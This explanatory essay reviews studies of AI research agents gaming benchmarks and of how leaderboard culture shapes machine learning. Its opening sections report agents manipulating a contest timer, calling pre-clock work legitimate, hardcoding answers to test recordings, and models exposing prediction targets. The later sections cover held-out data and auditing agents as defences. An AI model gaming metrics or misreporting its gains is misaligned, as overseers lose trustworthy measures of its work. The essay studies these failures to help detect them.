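An agent can make a real improvement and game the score in the same run. In a speed contest from July 2026, agents had to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on one graphics chip. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 started from the fastest known program, which took 1.98 seconds. The contest's timer showed a 22.0% improvement. After the researchers removed the gaming from Fable's best run and repeated the training 200 times, the audited time was 1.83 seconds, a 7.6% improvement.

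The real gain came mainly from training on shrunken images first and then on full-sized ones. Researchers often do this with ImageNet, but the earlier record programs for CIFAR-10 had not. Fable arrived at this method in four of its five runs. The false gain came from changing what the timer measured, for example by doing some work before the clock started or resubmitting the program to try to get a faster machine. Gaming may not explain the whole difference between 22.0% and 7.6%, because the contest's timer worked slightly differently from the audit's and measured each program only 4 to 16 times.

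Fable often turned to these tricks after it had declared its work finished and the scaffold had prompted it to keep improving. It tended to call only its other speedups "genuine", which suggests that it distinguished them from the tricks, though it described doing work before the clock started as a legitimate technique. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also tried to change what the timer measured, but less persistently. Neither could beat the record program, so Fable was the best at the task in this contest as well as the agent that gamed the measurement most.

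### Stored verses

In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on a problem from their own app, which checks whether people have memorized the Quran correctly. A program receives an error-filled transcript of a recitation and must identify the verses and split the text between them. It must also reject recordings that are not recitations. The score adds up the errors, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

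Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex, using GPT-5.5, each made three attempts. They had the same instructions and could run up to 30 experiments within an hour. Both agents arrived at much the same method. Claude Code then stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and refused to add special cases for individual recordings. Codex continued, and its final programs contained between 19 and 41 stored verse numbers. Many were answers to particular test recordings, though a few may have been legitimate constants. The instructions did not forbid storing answers, and the scoring program displayed the correct verses whenever an agent got one wrong.

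The researchers then made four changes at once. They held out 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents so, stopped displaying correct answers and kept each run's files separate. After these changes, Codex no longer stored any answers.

| Result | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study: stored verse numbers in each run | 0, 0, 0 | 39, 19, 41 |
| First study: average score on visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
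| Second study: average held-out error in finding and splitting verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Second study: average held-out score, including rejections | 0.121 | 0.251 |

Codex's programs were better than Claude Code's at finding and splitting verses in new recordings, although the researchers had expected them to transfer badly. Codex's full score was worse because one of its three programs failed to reject a recording that was not a recitation, which added 0.5 to that program's score. The held-out data contained only two such recordings, and there were too few runs to establish which agent is better overall.

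An agent willing to store answers can also find a good general method. In the first study, Codex was already slightly ahead after 13 experiments, before it made most of its special cases. The held-out results come from the second study, so they do not measure how well the programs with stored answers would have transferred. One of Codex's later programs scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the app's existing hand-built software, and the developers now use that program in the app. The old software was not designed for this particular score, so the comparison exaggerates its disadvantage.

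### What held-out data can and cannot catch

Stored answers are useless on recordings that an agent has never seen, so testing on hidden data revealed the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH*. On the task scored by accuracy, the typical run that the judges called gaming did 25 percentage points worse on hidden data than on the public test, while the typical honest run did half a point worse. This gap shows how large the false gains were, but it does not independently confirm the judges' verdicts, because they saw both scores before deciding.

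It is harder to show that held-out data alone prevents gaming. Askarbekuly and colleagues can't tell which of their four changes stopped the memorizing. Still, an agent has little reason to store answers that won't count, and no easy way to store them when the scoring program doesn't reveal them. Zhong and colleagues also changed several things after their pilot. They repaired the tasks, moved the test data out of the agents' reach and had a second agent compute the final scores. A third agent then checked the records of each run for gaming and found none across 25 tasks and four agents.

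These agents also had an explicit rule against cheating. A similar warning had only a small effect in *BAITBENCH*, so removing the test data probably mattered more than the rule, but the tasks were too different to be sure. Despite these restrictions, all four agents improved on the published results on average.

Held-out examples don't help when an agent can manipulate the metric. In the speed contest, Fable's network could reach 94% accuracy on new photographs and the reported time would still be wrong. To catch that, someone has to rerun the program with a timer that the agent can't influence. Test answers must also stay secret. The PetFinder contest kept its test labels from entrants, but the winning team apparently found them online, and its cheating was discovered only because Minixhofer read the code.

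Agents can do some of this reading. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) use one to search the records of finished runs for signs of gaming, such as altered grading code or suspiciously perfect results. They developed it by planting known kinds of gaming for it to find. Zhong and colleagues gave the five gamed runs from their pilot to auditing agents based on three companies' models, and every agent caught all five. Those cases were severe, though, and the researchers warn that an auditor could miss something subtler, such as an agent interpreting an ambiguous task in its own favor.

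Developers who train an agent by rewarding its score on hidden examples need a second hidden set, which they never use for rewards, to find out whether its methods work on new data.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

These figures don't show how often agents or people cheat in ordinary research. The 57.1% comes from tasks that researchers designed to tempt agents. The human cases are the ones that someone happened to discover, and nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Minixhofer needed months to find one even though he had the winning program. Researchers can also discard an unflattering experiment without leaving a trace, while an agent's commands are usually recorded.

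People also had more to lose than the agents did. Baidu's team leader and the Kaggle winner both lost their jobs, and their names appeared in the press. The agents faced no comparable penalty after a run, and in most of the studies nobody told them their work would be audited. METR's paid testers are the closest match to the agents, but they too had different ways to cheat and different things to lose by it.

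These studies also can't show which part of an agent's training, if any, caused the gaming. Claude Code and Codex differ in both model and scaffold, so either could explain why only one of them stored verses. Prasad and colleagues tested the scaffold's effect by moving two models to a different one. GPT-5.4's gaming rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. The scaffold was therefore probably not the main reason these two models gamed the tasks, but the instructions, pretraining or any later stage of training could still have caused it.

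METR suspects that reinforcement learning on scored tasks leads models to game its tests. The tests probably resemble the settings in which developers train models to get high scores, so a model that learned to game those settings might do the same in the tests. The shift that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3 during reinforcement learning makes this explanation more plausible. Testing it on research tasks would require the same kind of comparison between copies of one model saved at different points in training, but most outside researchers have access only to the finished model.

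## How one score narrows the questions asked and the ideas tried

Even a score that nobody games may measure something much narrower than its name suggests. A field or model that works toward that score for long enough may stop trying much else.

### What a benchmark leaves out

GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, is short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. In 2021, Raji, Bender and colleagues argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that neither GLUE nor ImageNet can measure anything so general. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from Sesame Street, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

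The complaint is about construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. To test language understanding in general, GLUE's makers would have needed a theory of what understanding consists of, and tasks chosen to match it. Raji and colleagues think benchmark makers mostly use whatever data is easy to get. They cite Kiri Wagstaff's observation that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. They object less to benchmarks for a specific practical job, such as transcribing speech, because people can check whether the test resembles the job.

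Even a practical-sounding benchmark can fail that check. Many researchers tested text-writing programs on WeatherGov, a collection of weather forecasts. Reiter, who works on text generation, reports in *I dont like leaderboards* that a rule-based program had written the forecasts, so researchers were building neural networks to imitate software that already existed. He also lists questions that leaderboards leave out, such as what users want, how to maintain a system as the world changes, and how badly it behaves in the worst case.

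Reiter has seen "zillions" of papers with small leaderboard gains and found very few worth reading. Reiter also doubts that researchers can learn much about language by slightly beating the state of the art. This is one experienced reader's judgment, and insights are harder to count than the datasets and methods researchers use.

### Fewer datasets and fewer methods

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, such as face recognition. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

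G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average use per dataset. Multiplying by n / (n − 1) corrects for small samples, so that the result is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, which is what five datasets with 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 uses would give. Allowing for the size and age of each task, the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

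Researchers also often borrowed datasets from other tasks. In the median task, 57.8% of the datasets that papers used were borrowed, and in computer vision the figure was 71.9%. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Across the whole field, datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all dataset uses. Language researchers borrowed less (27.4%), and concentration in their dataset use rose more slowly, or possibly not at all.

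Some concentration is useful, because two methods are hard to compare unless someone has tested them on the same data, and a large dataset may cost more than most universities can afford. Koch and colleagues acknowledge both points. Researchers could also try very different methods on a single dataset, so these figures alone don't show that ideas became less varied.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) estimated how often researchers published on different machine learning methods from 1993 to 2018. Work on deep learning grew rapidly after 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed flat even though the field was growing fast. Researchers also stopped judging methods on some other qualities, such as how little data they needed. Early papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, but tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced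 those plots.

Koch and Peterson partly blame career incentives. If only a record counts as a significant contribution, the safest plan is to make a small change to the current best model. But they also cite graphics chips, very large datasets and the companies that could afford both as causes. Bigger networks kept getting better results, so many researchers would probably have switched to them under any system of evaluation.

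Shared scores have also helped unpopular ideas. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one, although linguists had dismissed statistical methods as "dumb engineering". It won decisively the next year, which settled a debate that had gone on for years. ImageNet later helped neural networks gain acceptance in the same way. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls the stigma around deep learning and says that without benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept it.

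This is a good defense of benchmarks as a way to choose between methods that already work. It applies less well to a method that needs ten years of development before it can compete. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks through long periods when other methods were more fashionable. If they had all needed to set a benchmark record every year, AlexNet might not have existed in 2012.

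### Training a model on the results of its ideas

The experiment by Si and colleagues is the closest direct test of how a score affects a model's choice of ideas. They built a system that takes a research idea in ordinary English and returns a score. A coding model reads the idea and the existing training program, then writes ten versions of the code change the idea requires. If a version doesn't fit into the program, the model gets two chances to repair it. A scheduler then finds free GPUs for the first version that fits, and a worker machine runs the experiment.

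They set two problems:

- **Pre-training.** The idea had to improve how a small language model with 124 million weights learns to predict web text. Each experiment ran for 25 minutes on eight chips, and the reward was 1 divided by the validation loss.
- **Post-training.** The idea had to improve on GRPO for teaching a model with 1.5 billion weights to solve math problems. The reward was the highest validation accuracy that the model reached within a fixed time.

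In early trials, models several times changed the language model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues therefore froze the evaluation settings and kept the code that checks math answers out of the models' reach.

They then used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose better ideas. In each round it wrote 128 ideas for pre-training or 256 for post-training. An idea that produced no valid result got a reward of zero. They trained only Qwen3-30B on these rewards and left the coding model unchanged.

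The average reward rose on both problems, from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds in post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in pre-training. But the best score in each round went up and down without a clear trend. Even the improved post-training average was well below the 0.480 that the unmodified program scored, partly because failed ideas counted as zero.

The model increasingly proposed the same two simple ideas, which made up 51 of its 128 pre-training proposals at the start and 119 at the end. One replaced RMSNorm, a way of rescaling the signals inside a network, with the older LayerNorm. The other averaged the network's weights over successive points in training.

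The model also reasoned less before each proposal. In the first 20 rounds, the ideas with the longest reasoning were the least likely to run. Si and colleagues suspect that long reasoning led to complicated ideas, which the coding model often failed to implement, and that training therefore pushed the model toward shorter reasoning.

### Why safe ideas won

The rewards explain much of this. The original pre-training program had a loss of 3.255, which gives a reward of 0.307. The best idea from a separate search, in which no model was trained, had a loss of 3.141 and would get a reward of 0.318. Finding it would therefore raise the reward by only 0.011 over changing nothing, while a crash would lower it by 0.307, about 27 times as much.

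Suppose a safe idea runs without crashing 95% of the time and reaches a loss of 3.25, while a bold one runs 40% of the time and reaches 3.14. The safe idea scores 0.292 on average and the bold one 0.127. The bold idea would have to run 92% of the time to match the safe one's average. The rise in the average score may even come mostly from fewer crashes. If every idea that ran had exactly matched the original program, the rise from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran grew from 63% to 80%.

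Another cause is that reinforcement learning favors whatever a model already does often. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop in which the rich get richer. In a simplified model with one adjustable preference per idea, the average change in the preference for idea i is proportional to

pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)

where pᵢ is how often the model proposes the idea, Rᵢ is the idea's reward and R̄ is the average reward. If two ideas are equally good, but the model proposes one 40% of the time and the other 5%, the first gets eight times the push. It then becomes more common still. The two ideas that took over in Si and colleagues' experiment already made up 40% of proposals before training.

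*REI* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a model that proposes improvements to recommender systems. Changing a recommender's loss function, the formula it minimizes in training, can quickly raise the score. Adding a way to represent a user's separate interests may help little at first, even if it would help more after further work. The model proposed certain kinds of idea more often from the start, and reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency.

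Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem and stopped each one early. Showing the model earlier experiments in its prompt brought no significant improvement. A bonus for longer output stopped the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward no longer rose. A penalty for reusing words from the previous round's ideas kept the proposals varied, but the rewards were not much better than before. So variety alone may not be enough to improve the rewards, at least with a model of this size.

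### Searching without training

Si and colleagues also ran an evolutionary search, which did not change the models' weights. In each round, a model received earlier ideas and their scores. At first, half of its proposals combined the strengths of successful ideas and half aimed to be completely different. Later rounds put more effort into refining what had worked.

| Problem | Original program | Best result from search | Best human result |
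|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to reach a target loss) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result of 68.8% was the best student entry in a Stanford course that set the same problem as an assignment. The human result of 2.1 minutes was the record on a public leaderboard where specialists had been competing to speed up the same training task.

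The search also narrowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the 69.4% solution in an early round by removing some of GRPO's standard features and carefully tuning the settings. It used the same approach in every later round and never beat that score. GPT-5 also stopped improving early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions.

The search used some of the strongest models then available, while the trained model was much smaller, so these results don't show that search beats training. A fair comparison would use the same model and the same number of experiments for both.

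Agents can also start with a narrow range of ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared agents' ideas with human papers in the same research areas by measuring how far apart the ideas were. The agents' ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, 7.5% lower than the papers' 0.599. Ideas from different models and scaffolds often overlapped too, so using several models may add less variety than hoped.

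Garikaparthi and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they asked agents to help a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined a small set of added weights with a penalty for changing the old weights that mattered most, though the agents gave their methods different names, such as SACL and CoSiLoRA. The prompt strongly encouraged them to consider many ideas or look for inspiration in the literature, but they rarely did.

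Training or prompts could again be the cause, and repeated selection can make the narrowness worse. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes how agents in loops like Karpathy's settle on a shrinking set of edits that reliably improve the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system.

### How far a model resembles a cautious researcher

A researcher who needs a paper before applying for jobs has a similar reason to avoid ideas that may not work. Reviewers who demand record scores strengthen that reason, because a bold idea that falls just short may not get published. But researchers also have a strong reason to make at least a small improvement, since merely matching the state of the art is rarely enough for a paper. Si and colleagues' model had almost no such reason, because an idea that left the pre-training program's loss unchanged earned 96% of the reward for the best idea.

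A researcher can also spend another month fixing a promising program that crashes, but the model got a zero and no second try, even when the idea was good and the coding model had failed to implement it. Si and colleagues list several promising ideas that failed this way. Better coding models should reduce this part of the problem.

The largest difference may be that a few stubborn researchers can keep working on an unpopular method, while the trained model's proposals all came from one set of weights. Once the model had almost stopped proposing an idea, that idea could earn hardly any reward, however good it was. Developers can, however, go back to an earlier copy of a model, which a research field can't do.

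### Rewarding the best attempt

If the aim is a discovery, developers could reward a model for its best attempt and ignore the rest. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) does this with an objective called max@k, the expected value of the highest reward in k attempts:

max@k = E[max(r₁, …, rₖ)]

The bold idea is a better choice than the safe one when each gets at least seven attempts. With four attempts at each, the expected best reward is 0.308 for the safe idea and 0.277 for the bold one. With eight, the safe idea stays at 0.308 and the bold one rises to 0.313, because the bold idea will almost certainly run at least once. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), the main purpose of training on the best of several attempts is to keep a model's answers diverse so that it continues to explore.

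Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used a smoother version. Their "entropic" objective is log E[e^(βR)], where R is the reward. When β is close to zero, maximizing it is nearly the same as maximizing the average, and as β grows only the highest reward matters. Each attempt gets a weight of e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR), and subtracting 1 from the weight gives its advantage. (The full method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior.)

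Take eight attempts at a research problem, of which four crash, three use a safe idea and one makes a discovery. With β set to 50, the two methods give these advantages:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under the entropic objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four crashes | 0 | −1.00 each | −1.00 each |
| Three safe ideas | 0.50 | +0.92 each | −0.86 each |
| One discovery | 0.58 | +1.23 | +6.58 |

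GRPO reinforces the three safe attempts combined more than twice as much as the discovery, while the entropic objective trains the model to make safe attempts less often.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained an open OpenAI model on one problem at a time, with 512 attempts in each of 50 steps, for about $500 per problem. On one type of graphics chip, the model's program for a standard calculation ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. The method also improved the known bound on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876 (lower is better). It starts many attempts from good earlier solutions, so these records don't show how much the new objective contributed by itself.

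This approach suits a developer who wants one solution and doesn't care what the model is like afterward, which is a different aim from training an agent to do research in general. It is also risky when scores are noisy or can be gamed. If the 0.58 in the table came from a lucky seed or leaked labels, the entropic objective would reinforce that attempt much more strongly than GRPO would. Developers who reward the best attempt therefore have more reason to rerun it.

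### An agent that never questioned its metric

Even a model that tries many ideas may be working toward the wrong goal. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, used Karpathy's method at Amazon for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. In one project, the agent had to improve a system that organizes books into groups, like the sections and shelves of a shop. Its main score, weighted coherence, measured how similar the books in a group were:

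weighted coherence = 0.5 L₁ + 0.3 L₂ + 0.2 L₃

L₁ is the average similarity within the broadest groups, and L₂ and L₃ are the same for successively narrower ones.

The agent found it could raise the score by allowing more groups. Smaller groups contain more similar books, but many of the narrowest ones held only one book, which made them useless for browsing. The researchers limited the number of levels and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. They now had targets for coherence, consistent genres and group size, and no experiment in 15 runs met all three.

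The agent never suggested that the metric was flawed or that the targets might be incompatible, a failure Chandran and colleagues call "metric fixation". They gave the agent more metrics and explained why each one mattered to customers. This helped somewhat, but people still had to notice when the score no longer reflected what they wanted. The researchers eventually concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a separate step, outside the model, to handle the conflict.

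The set-up partly explains this. The agent's job was to raise the score, and as a sensible precaution against gaming, it could change the model but not the evaluation. An employee with the same instructions might also have kept quiet. But the agent never objected to the metric, which it could have done without permission to change it.

In the other project, an agent did look beyond its score. It was improving book recommendations, measured by how often a customer's next purchase was among six suggested books. While testing an unrelated change, it noticed that the existing system covered only about 17% of the catalog, because the other books had no record of being bought with anything else. Without being asked, it designed a way to place those books using their descriptions, which increased coverage 5.8-fold but did not raise the score.

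The agent could see the gap because its instructions included statistics about the data. Chandran and colleagues think it would otherwise have kept improving recommendations for the 17% indefinitely. They also say that metric fixation could not occur in this project, since it had only one metric. That seems too generous, because an agent with a single metric can still fail to check whether it is the right one, and the researchers had not yet tested whether a higher score led to better results for customers.

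## What score-driven researchers learned and did not learn

Image classifiers, speech recognizers and language models improved enormously while researchers chased benchmark records, so chasing records can't have stopped the field from finding good methods. It is less clear how well those methods work on other data, or whether the people who found them became better judges of ideas.

### The defense of leaderboards

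In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt accepts the usual objections to benchmarks, such as gaming, narrow goals and poor transfer to the real world. He still considers competition on leaderboards the main way that machine learning has advanced. If the progress is real, he argues, benchmarks must have worked in some sense, even though researchers broke the rules of statistics in using them. He calls this an observation made in hindsight rather than a scientific lesson.

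In his view, a benchmark's ranking of models carries over to other datasets. A classifier's accuracy can change a great deal from one dataset to the next, but the better of two classifiers usually stays better. Researchers could therefore try out network designs on CIFAR-10, where experiments need little compute, and scale up only the promising ones to ImageNet. Even quite a crude benchmark can serve this purpose. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* cites an estimate that about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label. This ambiguity lowers scores but need not change the ranking.

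Hardt makes this case for the image benchmarks of the 2010s and is less confident about newer ones. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, so one model may beat another only because it has seen more material that resembles the test. He suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a weak model can also change the order of the top models.

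Ben Recht, whose team built the new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gave a similar account in a talk at a conference on AI and culture. Recht (2026) argues in *Benchmarking Culture* that machine learning has no foundation beyond evaluation. He says a successful paper demonstrates that a method predicts something well, and other researchers believe it because they can get the data and code. He credits the ImageNet contest with the field's switch to neural networks. He also points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which did so well in a prediction contest that people declared the problem solved. He doubts that people can use leaderboards to judge today's commercial models in the same way, and expects customers to judge them by choosing which ones to pay for.

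Recht also explains why negative results count for little in this culture. If a paper reports that nobody can predict Y from X, someone may change the rules slightly, succeed, and make fun of the paper online. The field therefore accumulates many demonstrations but keeps a much poorer record of what failed and why.

### A dataset unlike ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it, to find out how much this progress depended on ImageNet itself. It matches the size of ImageNet's contest data, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each, but shares none of its classes. ImageNet has more than a hundred kinds of dog, while ImageNot has unrelated classes such as "cleats" and "batter". A program chose the pictures from a web crawl by their captions, and nobody checked the labels.

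Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network designs from scratch, including AlexNet from 2012 and ConvNeXt from 2022. They knew which ranking to expect and could have unconsciously kept tuning until they got it, so they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. AlexNet scored about 40% and the best design about 60%, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet, so the best design's accuracy was about one and a half times AlexNet's in both cases.

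Salaudeen and Hardt found that ImageNot ranks networks in the same order as ImageNet, which is strong evidence that the major advances were not quirks of one dataset. But they chose popular designs that had already won out over a decade of competition, so the experiment leaves open what happened to the many smaller improvements that were published and then disappeared. It also can't show that researchers would have invented the same networks if they had been competing on ImageNot.

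People rarely train an image classifier from scratch. They usually take a network already trained on ImageNet and continue training it on their own pictures, which is called fine-tuning. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) fine-tuned 16 networks on 12 other datasets, with pictures of food, cars, pets and other subjects. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on the other datasets was 0.96. When they trained the same designs from scratch, the correlation fell to 0.55. It was 0.86 on the larger datasets but only 0.29 on those with fewer than 10,000 training images.

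They also found that chasing ImageNet accuracy could do damage that the ImageNet score didn't show. In another test, they froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its output. When they used the networks as developers had published them, ImageNet accuracy barely predicted the results. The cause was four choices developers had made in training some of the networks, such as label smoothing, which discourages a network from being completely certain of its answers. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, so someone who looked only at that score would have had no reason to avoid them. But on the other datasets, the choices made about as much difference as replacing the best network with the worst.

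### Images from clinics and farms

All 12 of those datasets came from the web, as ImageNet did. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) later fine-tuned 19 networks on six datasets of images that people had collected for a practical purpose. They tuned each network extensively, but the results were less encouraging. For the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet, the table shows the average gain on each task that went with a 10-point gain on ImageNet. Every task's metric is on a scale from 0 to 100.

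| Task | Gain per 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in automatic wildlife photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing diseased cassava leaves | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | 0.0 |

The satellite task is not very informative, because almost every network already scored above 98.5%. The other tasks still had room for improvement. For eye disease, the winning entry in a Kaggle contest scored 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement with the clinicians. After extra tuning, Fang and colleagues got 0.896 from a 50-layer network and 0.890 from a 152-layer version, although the deeper one is better on ImageNet. Stronger distortion of the colors and shapes in the training images added about 0.03, far more than a newer network did.

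Networks improved on most of these tasks between AlexNet and VGG, a design from 2014, then largely stopped improving while ImageNet scores kept rising. Several years of ImageNet records therefore brought little benefit to an eye clinic or a cassava farmer. This doesn't contradict the ImageNot result, since ImageNot also consists of pictures from the web.

Kaggle contestants chase scores too, but they worked on the images that the clinics and farmers cared about. They found many of the techniques that helped on these tasks, including some that ImageNet researchers rarely used. So the trouble may come more from everyone competing on the same benchmark than from competing for a score.

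### Forty changes to the Transformer

Language research has a similar record. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer, a network design from 2017. Over the next few years, researchers published dozens of improvements to it, but the most widely used models adopted very few. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 variants in one codebase. They trained each on the same web text, then tested it on answering questions, summarizing and other tasks.

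Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement. Many of those that helped were small, such as replacing the formula that a network applies to its internal signals. Others made the model larger or slower. A third group came from the same codebase that the researchers used for the test. The best ideas are unlikely to have come from there by coincidence, so some gains probably depended on unreported details of the code.

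Narang and colleagues considered other explanations. They might have introduced bugs, so they asked the inventors of 12 of the techniques to check their work. Six replied, and all six confirmed it was correct. The new methods might also have needed different settings, since the experiment held settings fixed. The researchers tried 25 other configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer, and only two did better than the first attempt. The best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182.

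They argue that a useful improvement shouldn't need careful tuning. That makes sense for a busy engineer, but it is hard on the inventors, because the best settings can differ a great deal between methods, as the later comparison of optimizers showed. Some of the failed changes might have worked with the right settings. Even if so, their inventors had not identified the conditions under which they worked.

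The pattern seems to have continued. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 mostly newer changes on models with 1.2 billion weights. Six beat the baseline by more than its normal variation between runs, but only two still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. One of those two made training break down in a larger model with all three random seeds. The other raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%.

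That correction is strict, so it also rejects small but real gains. In models with three billion weights, Zhao and colleagues retested seven changes that had looked at least slightly helpful and that trained successfully. All seven beat the baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though the researchers ran the baseline at that size only once. So more than one of the 19 changes may be worth using.

### Credit for the wrong change

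A researcher can find a method that works and be wrong about why. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that many papers introduce several changes at once and never test which of them mattered. The usual test is an ablation, in which the researcher removes one change at a time and measures the score again. Suppose that three changes together raise accuracy by two points, and that removing either of the first two makes no difference. The third change probably caused the gain, but without the ablation, readers will copy all three.

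Sometimes none of the changes presented in a paper caused its higher score. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of language modeling records that researchers had credited to complicated new network designs. A later team traced the gains to better tuning. With equally good tuning, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, went to the top of the leaderboard. A student who had studied the papers that set those records would have learned very little about tuning, and much of what they learned about network design would have been wrong.

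In other cases, a good method came with a doubtful explanation. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, became very popular. Its inventors wrote that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", a term they never defined precisely. Later research suggested this explanation may be wrong, but by then other papers were repeating it as a well-known fact.

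Knowing why a method works matters when someone wants to use it elsewhere. An engineer who only knows that label smoothing raises ImageNet accuracy cannot foresee that it will hurt when the network is frozen and reused. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction or get a system to work. They also want reviewers to favor a paper that shows one simple idea working and two others failing over a paper that combines all three to get the same gain. Many reviewers prefer the combined version because it looks like more work.

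It can be reasonable to publish a method before finding out why it works. AlexNet combined several techniques without ablations, and some later turned out to be unnecessary, but the experiments were expensive and the result was important enough to publish at once. Some researchers might also specialize in finding methods while others explain them. Lipton and Steinhardt accept these points and admit having made some of the mistakes they criticize. But they reply that an ablation often takes only a few days, and that many of the papers behind deep learning's success were careful studies of how networks train.

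### Experts predict 45 results

If years of benchmark work have taught researchers which ideas succeed, they should be able to predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (a different Wen from the one who compared optimizers). They collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. Each pair came from a single paper that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them.

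Twenty-five language researchers made the predictions in groups of five, one group for each of five topics, and 68% of them had published on their assigned topic. They read summaries of two ideas without the results and picked the likely winner, which took about nine minutes per pair. Each group's majority vote counted as its prediction.

| Predictor | Correct out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
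| Majority of five experts | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best expert in each topic, picked afterwards | 27 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 29 | 64.4% |

The groups did about as well as chance. But the standard error is √(0.489 × 0.511 / 45), or about 7.5 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 34% to 64%. Experts like these could be modestly better than chance or somewhat worse.

The 60.0% is not evidence that a few experts had better judgment. Each topic had about nine pairs, and if five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. Reporting the best of 20 training runs inflates a score in the same way.

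The experts agreed with their own group's majority 75% of the time. Five people flipping coins would do so about 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts toward the majority. The experts therefore shared some opinions, but these didn't help them pick the winning ideas in these pairs. Wen and colleagues report that mathematically complicated ideas often misled the experts when the simpler idea had won. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising him to add equations to a paper because reviewers like them. Perhaps some researchers have learned what impresses reviewers better than what works, though 45 pairs are far too few to establish that.

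### The model's predictions

The model in the table was GPT-4.1. Wen and colleagues trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related older papers. It got seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did. If the two made unrelated mistakes, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear by chance about one time in five. The model's score of 77% on the full test of 1,585 pairs is much more precise, but no people took that test. Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, which may be why the model did worse on them.

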